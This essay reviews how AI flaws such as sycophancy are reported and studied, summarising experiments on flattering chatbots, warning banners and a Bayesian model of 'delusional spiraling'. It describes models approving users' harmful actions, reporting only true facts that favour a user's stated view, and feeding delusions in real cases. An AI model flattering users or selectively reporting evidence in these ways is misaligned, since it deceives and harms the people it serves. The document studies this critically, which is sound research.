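Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security holes, and researchers are trying to develop similar ones for AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a standard report. The report would identify the system, give the time of the incident, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy that the flaw violates. For bad replies, it should also state how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. The proposal would have a central body pass reports on to every company affected, because a trick that works on one assistant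 often works on others.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and found little agreement among them. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that some of the channels existed. Developers told them that to repair a flaw, they needed to know the model, its version, how the person had reached it (for example, through a website or another company's app) and the person's location, which can determine which laws apply. Most forms asked only for the name of the model or left the rest to an open text box.

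Some reporting channels also exclude the kind of fault that people post for fun. OpenAI pays for certain safety reports, but according to SecurityBrief UK, the programme doesn't cover ways of bypassing OpenAI's content rules that have no clear safety impact, such as tricks that only make a model use rude language. A report that a model had praised a bad song would probably not qualify either.

In July 2026 the FLARE-AI team opened a website where anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows only the questions relevant to the case (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The reporter can download the completed report or choose who receives it. A recipient can then address the flaw alone or coordinate repairs among several companies (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU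 researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*).

FLARE-AI's broad definition of a flaw includes behaviour that breaks a developer's own policy and has undesirable effects. Sycophancy should qualify, at least for ChatGPT, since OpenAI instructs its models to avoid it in the Model Spec. But when FLARE-AI launched, the site was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Someone who wanted OpenAI to notice a ridiculous reply that summer might reasonably have thought posting it on X would work better.

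### What a useful post should record

A poster can make a demonstration much more useful without filling in a form, by including these details:

- **The full transcript.** This should include earlier messages and any uploaded files.
- **The model and version.** If the app doesn't show the version, the poster can at least say whether they used text or voice, a free or paid account, and the company's own app or someone else's.
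- **The date and time.** A developer can use these to work out which version was running.
- **The settings.** These include custom instructions, the chosen personality and any option for longer reasoning.
- **The state of memory.** The poster should say whether memory was on and whether the chat was new. Repeating the test with memory off would show more, and would avoid publishing private details.
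- **The number of attempts.** This means all of them, including the ones in which the assistant did well, and ideally the poster should fix the number before starting.

Someone repeating Čeika's test might report that ChatGPT praised the noises in seven out of ten new chats on a paid account in December 2026, with memory and custom instructions off, and attach all ten replies. If the poster had decided on ten attempts beforehand, the 95% range for the failure rate under those conditions would be about 35% to 93%. That range is wide, but it rules out a failure rate as low as one in 10,000, which the original screenshot could not do.

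Selection can still mislead a developer. If a thousand people each made ten attempts and the true failure rate was 30%, about ten of them would see seven or more failures by chance, and their posts would probably spread furthest. But each post would contain enough detail for an engineer to run the same test several hundred times and estimate the true rate.

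## Experiments that warned people about a flattering assistant or showed them one

A carefully documented post can help an engineer without protecting the people who see it. Someone might laugh at ChatGPT's praise for a hopeless business plan, discuss a family quarrel with it that evening, and come away more convinced that they were right. Experiments from 2026 tested whether a warning prevents this. People who saw an explicit warning thought somewhat less of the flattering assistant, but the assistant still seemed to sway them about as much as everyone else.

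### The effect a warning would have to prevent

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, take the user's side. For each model, they counted only the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, and calculated the share that approved.

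On general requests for advice, human advisers approved in 39% of cases, and the models approved 48 percentage points more often on average. The team also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. It chose only posts where readers had voted against the poster, and the models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of them. One poster had left rubbish hanging on the branches of a tree. WYSU (2026) quotes Cheng's paraphrase of a typical AI reply, that this was "perfectly reasonable" because there were no bins.

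The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% only makes sense as a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design.

A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. When the models took a side, they approved 47% of the time. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 statements, so it approved of roughly one in ten overall.

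Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such replies affect users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, as the person whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live eight-turn chat with an approving or a disapproving assistant.

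Participants who got approval felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 point in the live chat. They were also less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour, by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined disputes but only half a point in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

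The comparison had no neutral assistant, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from flattery. Disapproving replies may have made people doubt themselves, which would widen the gap even if approval had no effect. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often read its replies as quiet approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object that the design does not show whether people end up worse off than if they had used no AI.

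One of the experiments with imagined disputes also gave early evidence that distrusting an adviser might not protect people from its influence. The researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants rated the supposed AI more than a point lower on moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity. But the approving reply influenced them to a similar degree whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

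The same experiment also found that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This made warnings look more promising, since making an assistant seem less objective might weaken its influence. Cheng and colleagues suggested AI literacy programmes based on inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened or explained example of manipulation so that they resist it later.

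### Warning banners above a live chat

Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng, tested the simplest version of this idea. They recruited people online who had been through a dispute similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. In the final sample, 2,610 people each discussed their own conflict with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns.

The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action the user had not asked about. If a participant never asked "Should I apologise?", the assistant would therefore not suggest it.

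The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat, which stayed there throughout:

- **No banner.** This was the comparison group.
- **Plain label.** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy warning.** After identifying the chatbot as AI, the banner continued: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Warning with harms.** The same text, followed by a sentence saying that this has been shown to damage people's relationships and well-being.

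The plain label, which recent legislative proposals have focused on, had no detectable effect on anything the team measured. Both longer warnings changed how participants rated the assistant.

The team reported the changes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The sycophancy warning lowered moral trust by 0.18, and the warning with harms lowered it by 0.16. Each warning lowered both perceived objectivity and trust in the assistant's competence by 0.11. Participants said they would be less likely to use the assistant again for similar questions, by 0.15 after the sycophancy warning and 0.11 after the warning with harms. Only the warning with harms clearly lowered the rated quality of the replies, by 0.14.

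These effects are small. At a d of 0.18, someone who saw the warning would rate the assistant's integrity lower than someone who saw no banner about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The results for the sycophancy warning on objectivity and competence only narrowly reached statistical significance, so they are less secure than the result on moral trust.

Neither warning made participants feel less understood, validated or cared for by the assistant. No banner clearly changed how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

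### What the threshold of 0.15 rules out

"No clear change" can mean that a banner has no useful effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues set d = 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. On the question about being in the right, that is about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale.

They also set a rule for interpreting the results. A banner would count as having no meaningful benefit if even the most favourable end of its 95% confidence interval fell short of 0.15, and as having worked if the whole interval was on the beneficial side of zero. Any other result would be inconclusive.

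In the table below, a positive number always means a benefit, either feeling less in the right or being more willing to make amends.

| Outcome and banner | Estimated benefit | 95% interval | Rules out a benefit of 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right: plain label | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Too close to tell after rounding |
| In the right: sycophancy warning | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | No |
| In the right: warning with harms | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
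| Repair: plain label | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
| Repair: sycophancy warning | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
| Repair: warning with harms | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

No banner clearly worked, since every interval includes zero. But only two of the six intervals clearly rule out a benefit of the size the team had said would matter, and the results for the sycophancy warning are inconclusive on both outcomes. The abstract fairly says that the warnings did "not reliably reduce" sycophancy's influence. The paper's claim that no label reduced people's susceptibility goes a little further than the intervals support.

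The sample size explains most of this. With about 650 people per group, each interval extends roughly 0.11 on either side of the estimate, so it excludes 0.15 only if the estimate is below about 0.04. The team chose its sample to detect an effect of 0.15, and ruling out an effect of that size can take many more people. If the true benefit were 0.08, each group would need about 1,600 people for a typical result to exclude 0.15.

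An experiment on persuasion about public policy provides firmer evidence about the plain label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), with 1,500 participants, used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. The test ruled out effects larger than 0.15 for a label that only identified the chatbot as AI.

### How large the gap between perception and influence is

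The warning that included harms lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, so the fact that only the effects on ratings were statistically significant does not show that the warnings changed ratings more than judgement.

A better comparison is between the effect of a warning and the effect of flattery itself. Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment used nearly the same procedure, and their published averages and margins of error allow a rough conversion to the same units.

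| Outcome | Effect of a flattering assistant, from Cheng and colleagues | Effect of the sycophancy warning, from Ibrahim and colleagues | Approximate share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.27 | −0.18 | Two-thirds |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.31 | −0.15 | Half |
| Trust in competence | +0.31 | −0.11 | A third |
| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | +0.06 | A quarter |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 | An eighth |

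On these estimates the gap is real, and it is widest for the feeling of being in the right. Even at the most favourable end of the interval for that outcome, 0.19, the warning would undo less than a third of the effect. The evidence on repair is much weaker. The best estimate is that the warning undid a quarter of the damage, but the interval includes everything from a slight worsening to undoing about two-thirds.

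All these shares are approximate, because they combine two samples and because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. If flattery alone has a smaller effect than they measured, the warnings undid a larger share of it. Ibrahim and colleagues could have avoided the problem by including a group that talked to an ordinary assistant, but everyone in their experiment used the flattering one.

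Participants' ratings may also exaggerate how much their opinion of the assistant changed. After seeing a banner about its flattery for eight turns, people may rate it lower because that seems expected. The banner does not suggest an expected answer when they judge whether they were right to leave a friend off a guest list.

### What a demonstration could add to a banner

A lay demonstration lets people see for themselves a fault that a banner only describes. For quarrels, a clear demonstration would be the kind of paired test that Naveed and Fain ran on models. Viewers would watch one assistant tell two flatmates in turn that each was right about an unpaid bill. This might convince people who would ignore a banner or find it too abstract, but the banner experiment did not test that.

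Its results are still a reason for caution about posted failures. Participants could see the warning throughout the discussion of their quarrel, and it described the assistant they were using. Someone who watches a clip on TikTok usually sees a different task, such as counting letters or reviewing a recording, and may not ask an assistant about a quarrel until weeks later. If the clip only lowers that person's opinion of the assistant, it may offer no more protection than the warning did. A clip could still discourage someone from asking about a quarrel at all, which is a separate benefit.

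### Warnings on other subjects

Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, studied political discussions, in which a sycophantic assistant can make people surer of their views than their knowledge justifies. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels did not reduce this overconfidence, even though people might find it easier to discount an assistant that agrees with them about politics than one that takes their side in a personal quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues see this as the same pattern as in their own findings.

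Warnings have worked better against assistants that argue with the user. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that an assistant might have motives to persuade them, which cut its effect on their political attitudes by about half. Warnings about AI can therefore help in some cases, despite their failures with sycophancy.

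Warnings can also reduce the influence of manipulation without making people notice it more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with about 150 people on dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Alerts that appeared at the moment of manipulation reduced how often participants went along with it, but did not make them measurably more likely to flag it or to report afterwards that they had been aware of it.

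With roughly 30 people in each of five groups, the study could have been too small to detect a modest rise in awareness. Participants who trusted AI more tended to comply more, but the correlation was only 0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in compliance. If the relationship is similarly weak for sycophancy, a warning that slightly lowers trust would probably change little else. Tests of a warning therefore need to measure decisions or beliefs directly, because a questionnaire about trust predicts them poorly.

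### Whether assistants told to flatter resemble ordinary ones

The experiments on warnings mostly used assistants that researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. Instructing them this way makes the sycophancy reliable enough to study, but may also make it stronger or cruder than anything a normal user meets. The banner experiment used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since reported large reductions in sycophancy.

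In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the model instructed to flatter users approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did without special instructions. This suggests that its flattery was not much exaggerated.

An experiment by Hall and Hart on relationship problems had similar results. Lee (2026) describes it in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). In the experiment, 438 people talked to a validating chatbot, a challenging one or an unmodified popular model. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and explained their thinking more fully. The unmodified model had nearly the same effects as the validating one.

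*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also compared unmodified and deliberately sycophantic assistants. In the study, 557 people tried to find a hidden rule about numbers. The unmodified assistant made people less likely to find the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as the sycophantic one did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring about ordinary assistants. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30 that economists study, such as deciding how to divide an investment or how much money to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision either without an assistant, after chatting with an ordinary one, or after chatting with one told to be more sycophantic.

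The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not clearly push people further apart than they would have been without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the assistant to drive people apart.

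Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users pick up useful information from the assistant and allow for its usual bias. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models. The ordinary assistant was about as sycophantic as the average model, while the version with extra instructions was far more sycophantic than models on the market.

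These findings limit how far anyone can generalise from the experiments on quarrels, but they don't contradict them. An assistant can offer a statistic about investments or point out a step the user has missed. When someone describes a quarrel with a sister, the assistant has only that person's account, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who allows for the flattery then has little left to learn from the reply.

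An ordinary assistant also differs from an instructed one because it is sometimes right when it agrees. The banner appeared above an assistant instructed to take the user's side in every conversation, but in normal use it would also appear above deserved support. Anthropic estimated that its assistant Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, so a warning that did reduce the assistant's influence could lead people to dismiss sound encouragement in many of the other 91%.

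This affects what counts as an improvement in the experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues treated feeling less in the right as a benefit. That had some basis in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes, where Reddit readers had judged against the person. In the real conflicts, nobody had decided whether the participant was at fault, and some participants had probably behaved well. A person who left a party because an ex-partner was harassing them shouldn't feel less in the right because of a banner.

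### One conversation and an intention to apologise

In the banner experiment, participants talked to the assistant once and answered questions immediately afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who use an assistant for months learn to recognise its habits or come to depend on its approval.

Repeated use seems to have effects that a study of a single chat would miss. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a separate project led by Ibrahim, compared sycophantic and neutral assistants. After three weeks with a sycophantic assistant, people were less satisfied with their real social contacts and nearly as likely to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family.

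The outcomes are also statements about what people intend to do. The banner experiment measured repair by how strongly participants agreed with sentences such as "I should apologize for what happened". People often fail to do what they say they should, and a few will apologise after telling a researcher they had no reason to. The messages that Cheng and colleagues collected are closer to real behaviour, because participants had to write the apology or leave it out. But nobody sent the messages, and in the experiments with imagined disputes there was no real person to receive one.

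This weakness could make the results misleading both where warnings appeared to work and where they appeared to fail. A participant who reports being less likely to return to the assistant may still return to it.

### Whether using an assistant less would be a benefit

If warnings make people return less often, they could reduce sycophancy's total effect even if each conversation is just as persuasive. For example, someone who takes eight quarrels a year to a chatbot instead of ten has two fewer chances to be flattered. Ibrahim and colleagues count returning less often as reduced dependence, and it is the best argument for the warnings they tested.

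The value of a warning depends on what people do instead of asking the assistant. Cheng's advice, quoted by Stanford (2026), is not to use AI "as a substitute for people for these kinds of things". That is sensible for someone with a friend who will ask what the other person was thinking, but it helps less if the alternative is to brood alone or open a rival chatbot without a warning banner. Friends can also be too loyal to be honest. The human advisers in Cheng and colleagues' comparison included strangers on Reddit, who had no friendship to protect when telling someone they were in the wrong.

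Giving up an assistant for other kinds of questions could do harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, chatting with the ordinary, sycophantic assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. A person who sees it flatter both sides of a quarrel has reason to rely on it less for quarrels, but would rely on it too little if they also stopped using it to check calculations. The banner experiment measured only willingness to return with similar questions, so it can't show whether distrust spread to other kinds. Some viewers of Husk's clips did draw conclusions that broad.

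A warning that makes flattery less appealing might also affect developers. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to remove sycophancy while people prefer assistants that flatter them, and such a warning would weaken the incentive to keep it. That preference may have limits, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But a banner above every chatbot gives no company an advantage for improving. To reward a more honest assistant, the warning would have to disappear when a model passed a test for sycophancy.

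## Why knowing that an assistant flatters may not protect you

In the banner experiment, warnings lowered people's opinion of a flattering assistant without clearly changing how much it swayed them. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. People may not notice the flattery, or they may recognize it and respond to it anyway. They may think flattery only works on others. The assistant may also mislead them with true but one-sided facts, or never give them the example that would prove them wrong.

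### People often miss flattery while it is happening

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two programs, each of which trained a simple machine-learning model and contained four planted errors. Each student worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a chatbot that corrected mistaken ideas. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to share these guesses with the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot tended to support mistaken guesses.

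On average, the students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, though the 5% could have been chance. They brought a similar number of misconceptions to each chatbot, but they spent 47% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic one and 3% over-relying on the corrective one.

Even so, they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When the researchers asked the students what differences they had noticed, seven described something like sycophancy, five mentioned other differences such as formatting or tone, and twelve had noticed none. Some blamed themselves, including one student who thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions.

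Twelve of the 24 students already knew about the fault and described chatbots in everyday life that contradicted themselves to agree with the user. Eight of those twelve had failed to recognise sycophancy in the chatbot they had just used. The numbers are small, and the students had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, on different programs, which made comparison hard. But the results suggest that people can know about sycophancy in general and still miss it in a particular conversation.

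People may also mistake agreement for fairness. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which participants discussed political issues such as gun control and abortion with chatbots. Participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. A chatbot that lists reasons for gun control may seem well informed to someone who already supports it.

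If people were only failing to notice the flattery, the banners should have solved much of the problem, since they described the fault throughout the conversation. Noticing may not be necessary for protection. Bo and colleagues found that sycophancy did much less damage to the accuracy of frequent chatbot users' beliefs, although these users were no better at noticing it. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. Experience may teach people to discount an assistant's agreement even if they can't say what is wrong with it, whereas the banners told people what was wrong but did little to make them discount it.

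### How true facts can mislead

An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied this with a mathematical model of a conversation about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

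1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 60% of such rounds.
2. The assistant looks up two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The assistant chooses what to report. An impartial reply gives one of the two facts at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated.
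4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The model has one version in which a sycophantic assistant may invent facts and another in which it may only choose among true ones.

Suppose vaccines are safe, and a user who is completely undecided says she is worried about them. One of today's two headlines is about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other is about a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A sycophantic assistant that never lies tells her about the allergic reaction.

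An alarming headline has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. If the user thinks the assistant picked the headline at random, she should multiply her odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. Even odds become 3 to 2, so she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The other headline would have multiplied her odds by 2/3 and brought her back to 50%. The headline she heard was true, and it misled her only because the assistant left out the other one.

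The effect grows because the user's next opinion depends on what she has just heard. When she says she is worried, an assistant that always flatters will report an alarming headline unless both are reassuring, so she hears alarming news 64% of the time. When she says vaccines seem safe, she hears alarming news only if both headlines are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. An impartial assistant would give her alarming news 40% of the time, whatever she said.

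After three alarming headlines in a row, she is 77% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The chance that the next headline is alarming is then 0.77 × 0.64 + 0.23 × 0.16, or about 53%, so she is now more likely to move further from the truth than back towards it. Another user of the same assistant who happened to hear reassuring headlines first would probably become sure of the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Reaching that certainty takes twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones. The table compares these rates with the very low rate for an assistant that is always impartial.

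| | User assumes the assistant is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant may invent facts | Rises from almost zero to 50% as the share of sycophantic replies rises from none to all | Much lower, but above the impartial rate when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic; declines from 60% |
| Assistant reports only true facts | Lower than with invented facts, but above the impartial rate even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic | Lower than for the unsuspecting user, but above the impartial rate when 20% or more of replies are sycophantic |

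### What an ideal user gains from knowing

The user who knows about sycophancy doesn't know at first how often the assistant flatters. She works it out from its replies and gives its reports less weight if it agrees with her suspiciously often.

A user who knows that an assistant flatters can also learn more from unwelcome news. In the vaccine example, if she knew that the assistant always flattered but never lied, she would be 57% sure of the danger after hearing about the allergic reaction, instead of 60%. If it gave her reassuring news despite her worry, she would know that both headlines were reassuring and become 69% sure that vaccines are safe. Even for her, though, selected facts were more dangerous than made-up ones, probably because they make the flattery harder to detect.

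In Chandra and colleagues' model, knowing about sycophancy removes most of the risk, though they stress that it does not remove all of it. If a user starts out undecided and reasons correctly from an accurate description of the assistant, probability theory limits how often she can be both 99% sure and wrong to about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. An unsuspecting user makes the same error half the time with an assistant that always flatters and may invent facts. Chandra and colleagues point out that even small rates matter for a product with a billion users, since 0.1% of them is a million people.

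Conlon and Schwardmann's own model is more optimistic. In it, users correct for the sycophancy they expect, so the amount of sycophancy does not affect their choices. It misleads them only if they are naive about it or if it exceeds what they are used to.

Selected evidence alone therefore can't explain why the banners had so little effect. An ideal user would have allowed for the flattery, but most participants apparently allowed for little of it. Even with the banner, they had to estimate how often the assistant flattered people and imagine what it had left out.

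Real cases also fit the model poorly in one respect. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a major mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, both men came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral into delusion.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In the model, a user who knows that an assistant may flatter can easily detect flattery this frequent when the assistant may invent facts. However, signs of sycophancy such as praise are not the same as selective reporting. Everyone in the sample had also reported harm, so the study doesn't measure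 how many people receive similar flattery without harm.

Chandra and colleagues call their ideal user an upper bound on how well real people could resist, but this user spends up to 100 rounds on one question and hears only from the assistant. Most people can ask a doctor or a sceptical relative, or lose interest and stop. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* also cautions that it is still unknown how often such spirals happen to real users.

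### Facts change minds and praise makes the chat pleasant

Rathje and colleagues tested whether one-sided facts or flattery changes people's minds. Hedrih (2026) describes their third experiment, with 1,183 people, in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme and certain, and validation was mainly responsible for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

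*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, which few participants were likely to know well. Slanted information strongly affected attitudes towards the system, and a highly sycophantic tone had a smaller effect.

These results may partly explain the gap between how readers perceive an assistant and how much it influences them. A reader could take the sycophancy banner as a warning about the assistant's manner, think less of the assistant, and still believe the facts it gave. If so, a warning that the assistant might leave out the other side's best points should work better than a warning about flattery.

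The explanation has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, so the result applies to chatbots the researchers had instructed to agree or disagree. Personal quarrels also involve few facts an assistant could look up, though it can still be selective by giving only reasons that favour the user.

### Never seeing the example that would prove you wrong

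In the rule-finding experiment by Batista and Griffiths, the chatbot's selection was especially simple. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might then see 8-10-12, which follows the rule but also fits the wrong guess. Seeing 2-8-14 would have shown the guess was wrong. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions in five groups.

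| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about sequences, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions about sequences or praise | 5.9% |

The difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is large and clear. With about 100 people in each group, most of the smaller differences are uncertain, including the one between sequences chosen to fit a guess and those chosen to contradict it. Sequences that contradicted a guess may have helped less than random ones because 2-8-14 still suggests that the numbers must go up, while a random sequence may go down.

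Confidence rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and by almost 10 with the one that chose sequences to fit the guess, but it fell by 57 points with random sequences. Most people who saw random sequences still didn't find the rule, but they had learned that their guess was probably wrong.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically why this happens even to people who reason well. Suppose 60 people think the numbers must go up by two, and 40 have another idea. If the chatbot draws each person's next example from that person's own guess, the examples carry no information about which guess is right. On average the group still divides 60 to 40 afterwards, but its members are more confident because they mistakenly treat examples the chatbot produced to match their guesses as independent evidence.

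None of the five groups was warned about the problem, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a warning would have had. A warning might have prevented the unjustified rise in confidence, but participants still wouldn't have seen the sequence that ruled out a wrong guess, because the chatbot chose what they saw. If warned participants became as doubtful as those who saw random sequences, missing counterexamples wouldn't explain well why warnings fail to reduce sycophancy's influence.

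Users who describe a quarrel to an assistant are usually missing the other person's account, which might count against their own. A woman who tells an assistant that her sister ruined a birthday party may know that it tends to take her side, but she still won't learn from its reply that her sister had come straight from a night shift.

### Flattery that works although people see through it

People may also respond to praise they know is insincere. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied this response to advertising in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). Participants read a message from a shop that complimented their taste in fashion and had an obvious motive for doing so. When they had time to think, they took account of the motive and judged the shop less favourably. Their immediate reaction, which the researchers measured by making them answer quickly, remained favourable, and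 it influenced their later behaviour more than their considered opinion did.

A user who has read a warning may rate an assistant lower on integrity and still feel pleased when it calls her decision courageous. In the banner experiment, neither warning made people feel less validated or cared for. Some of Bo and colleagues' students treated a friendly, agreeable tone as a sign that the chatbot might be wrong, and one would have preferred a rude chatbot, but two said that a positive tone encouraged them to ask questions. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people recognised a chatbot's flattery and accepted it, including one who described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

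However, Chan and Sengupta measured how people felt about the flatterer, not whether they believed the compliment. Their finding better explains why someone might return to a flattering assistant than why that person feels in the right about a quarrel. But the banners slightly lowered people's stated intention to return and didn't clearly change how right they felt, which is roughly the opposite of what this explanation would predict. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because people may return despite what they say. Researchers could test it by recording whether people who had seen a warning actually returned.

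### Believing that flattery only works on others

People tend to expect persuasive messages to influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. Someone who watches ChatGPT tell Eddy Burback that he was a genius as a baby may conclude that the assistant is dangerous for gullible people but see no reason to be careful themselves.

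The sycophancy banner was meant to prevent this by warning readers directly that the chatbot might agree "even when you are wrong". But people who believe they are right can accept the warning and still think it doesn't apply to their own quarrel. When they do, the warning has the least effect on the people who need it most. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments may have reasoned similarly when they judged the agreeable chatbots to be unbiased.

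Flattery might even make people more confident that they are immune to it. In the same experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to consider themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People who feel unusually intelligent may also feel unusually hard to fool, although the researchers did not report testing this.

The evidence that the third-person effect weakens warnings about sycophancy is indirect. To test this, researchers could ask people, before warning them, how easily an assistant might sway them and how easily it might sway an average user. If the warning helped people who thought they were susceptible no more than those who felt immune, the third-person effect would not explain why warnings fail.

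### What watching a failure could change

A demonstration could help users most with noticing flattery. The students in Bo and colleagues' study used one chatbot after the other on different programs, so they never saw two replies to the same question. A video can show two such replies side by side, which teaches viewers what to look for.

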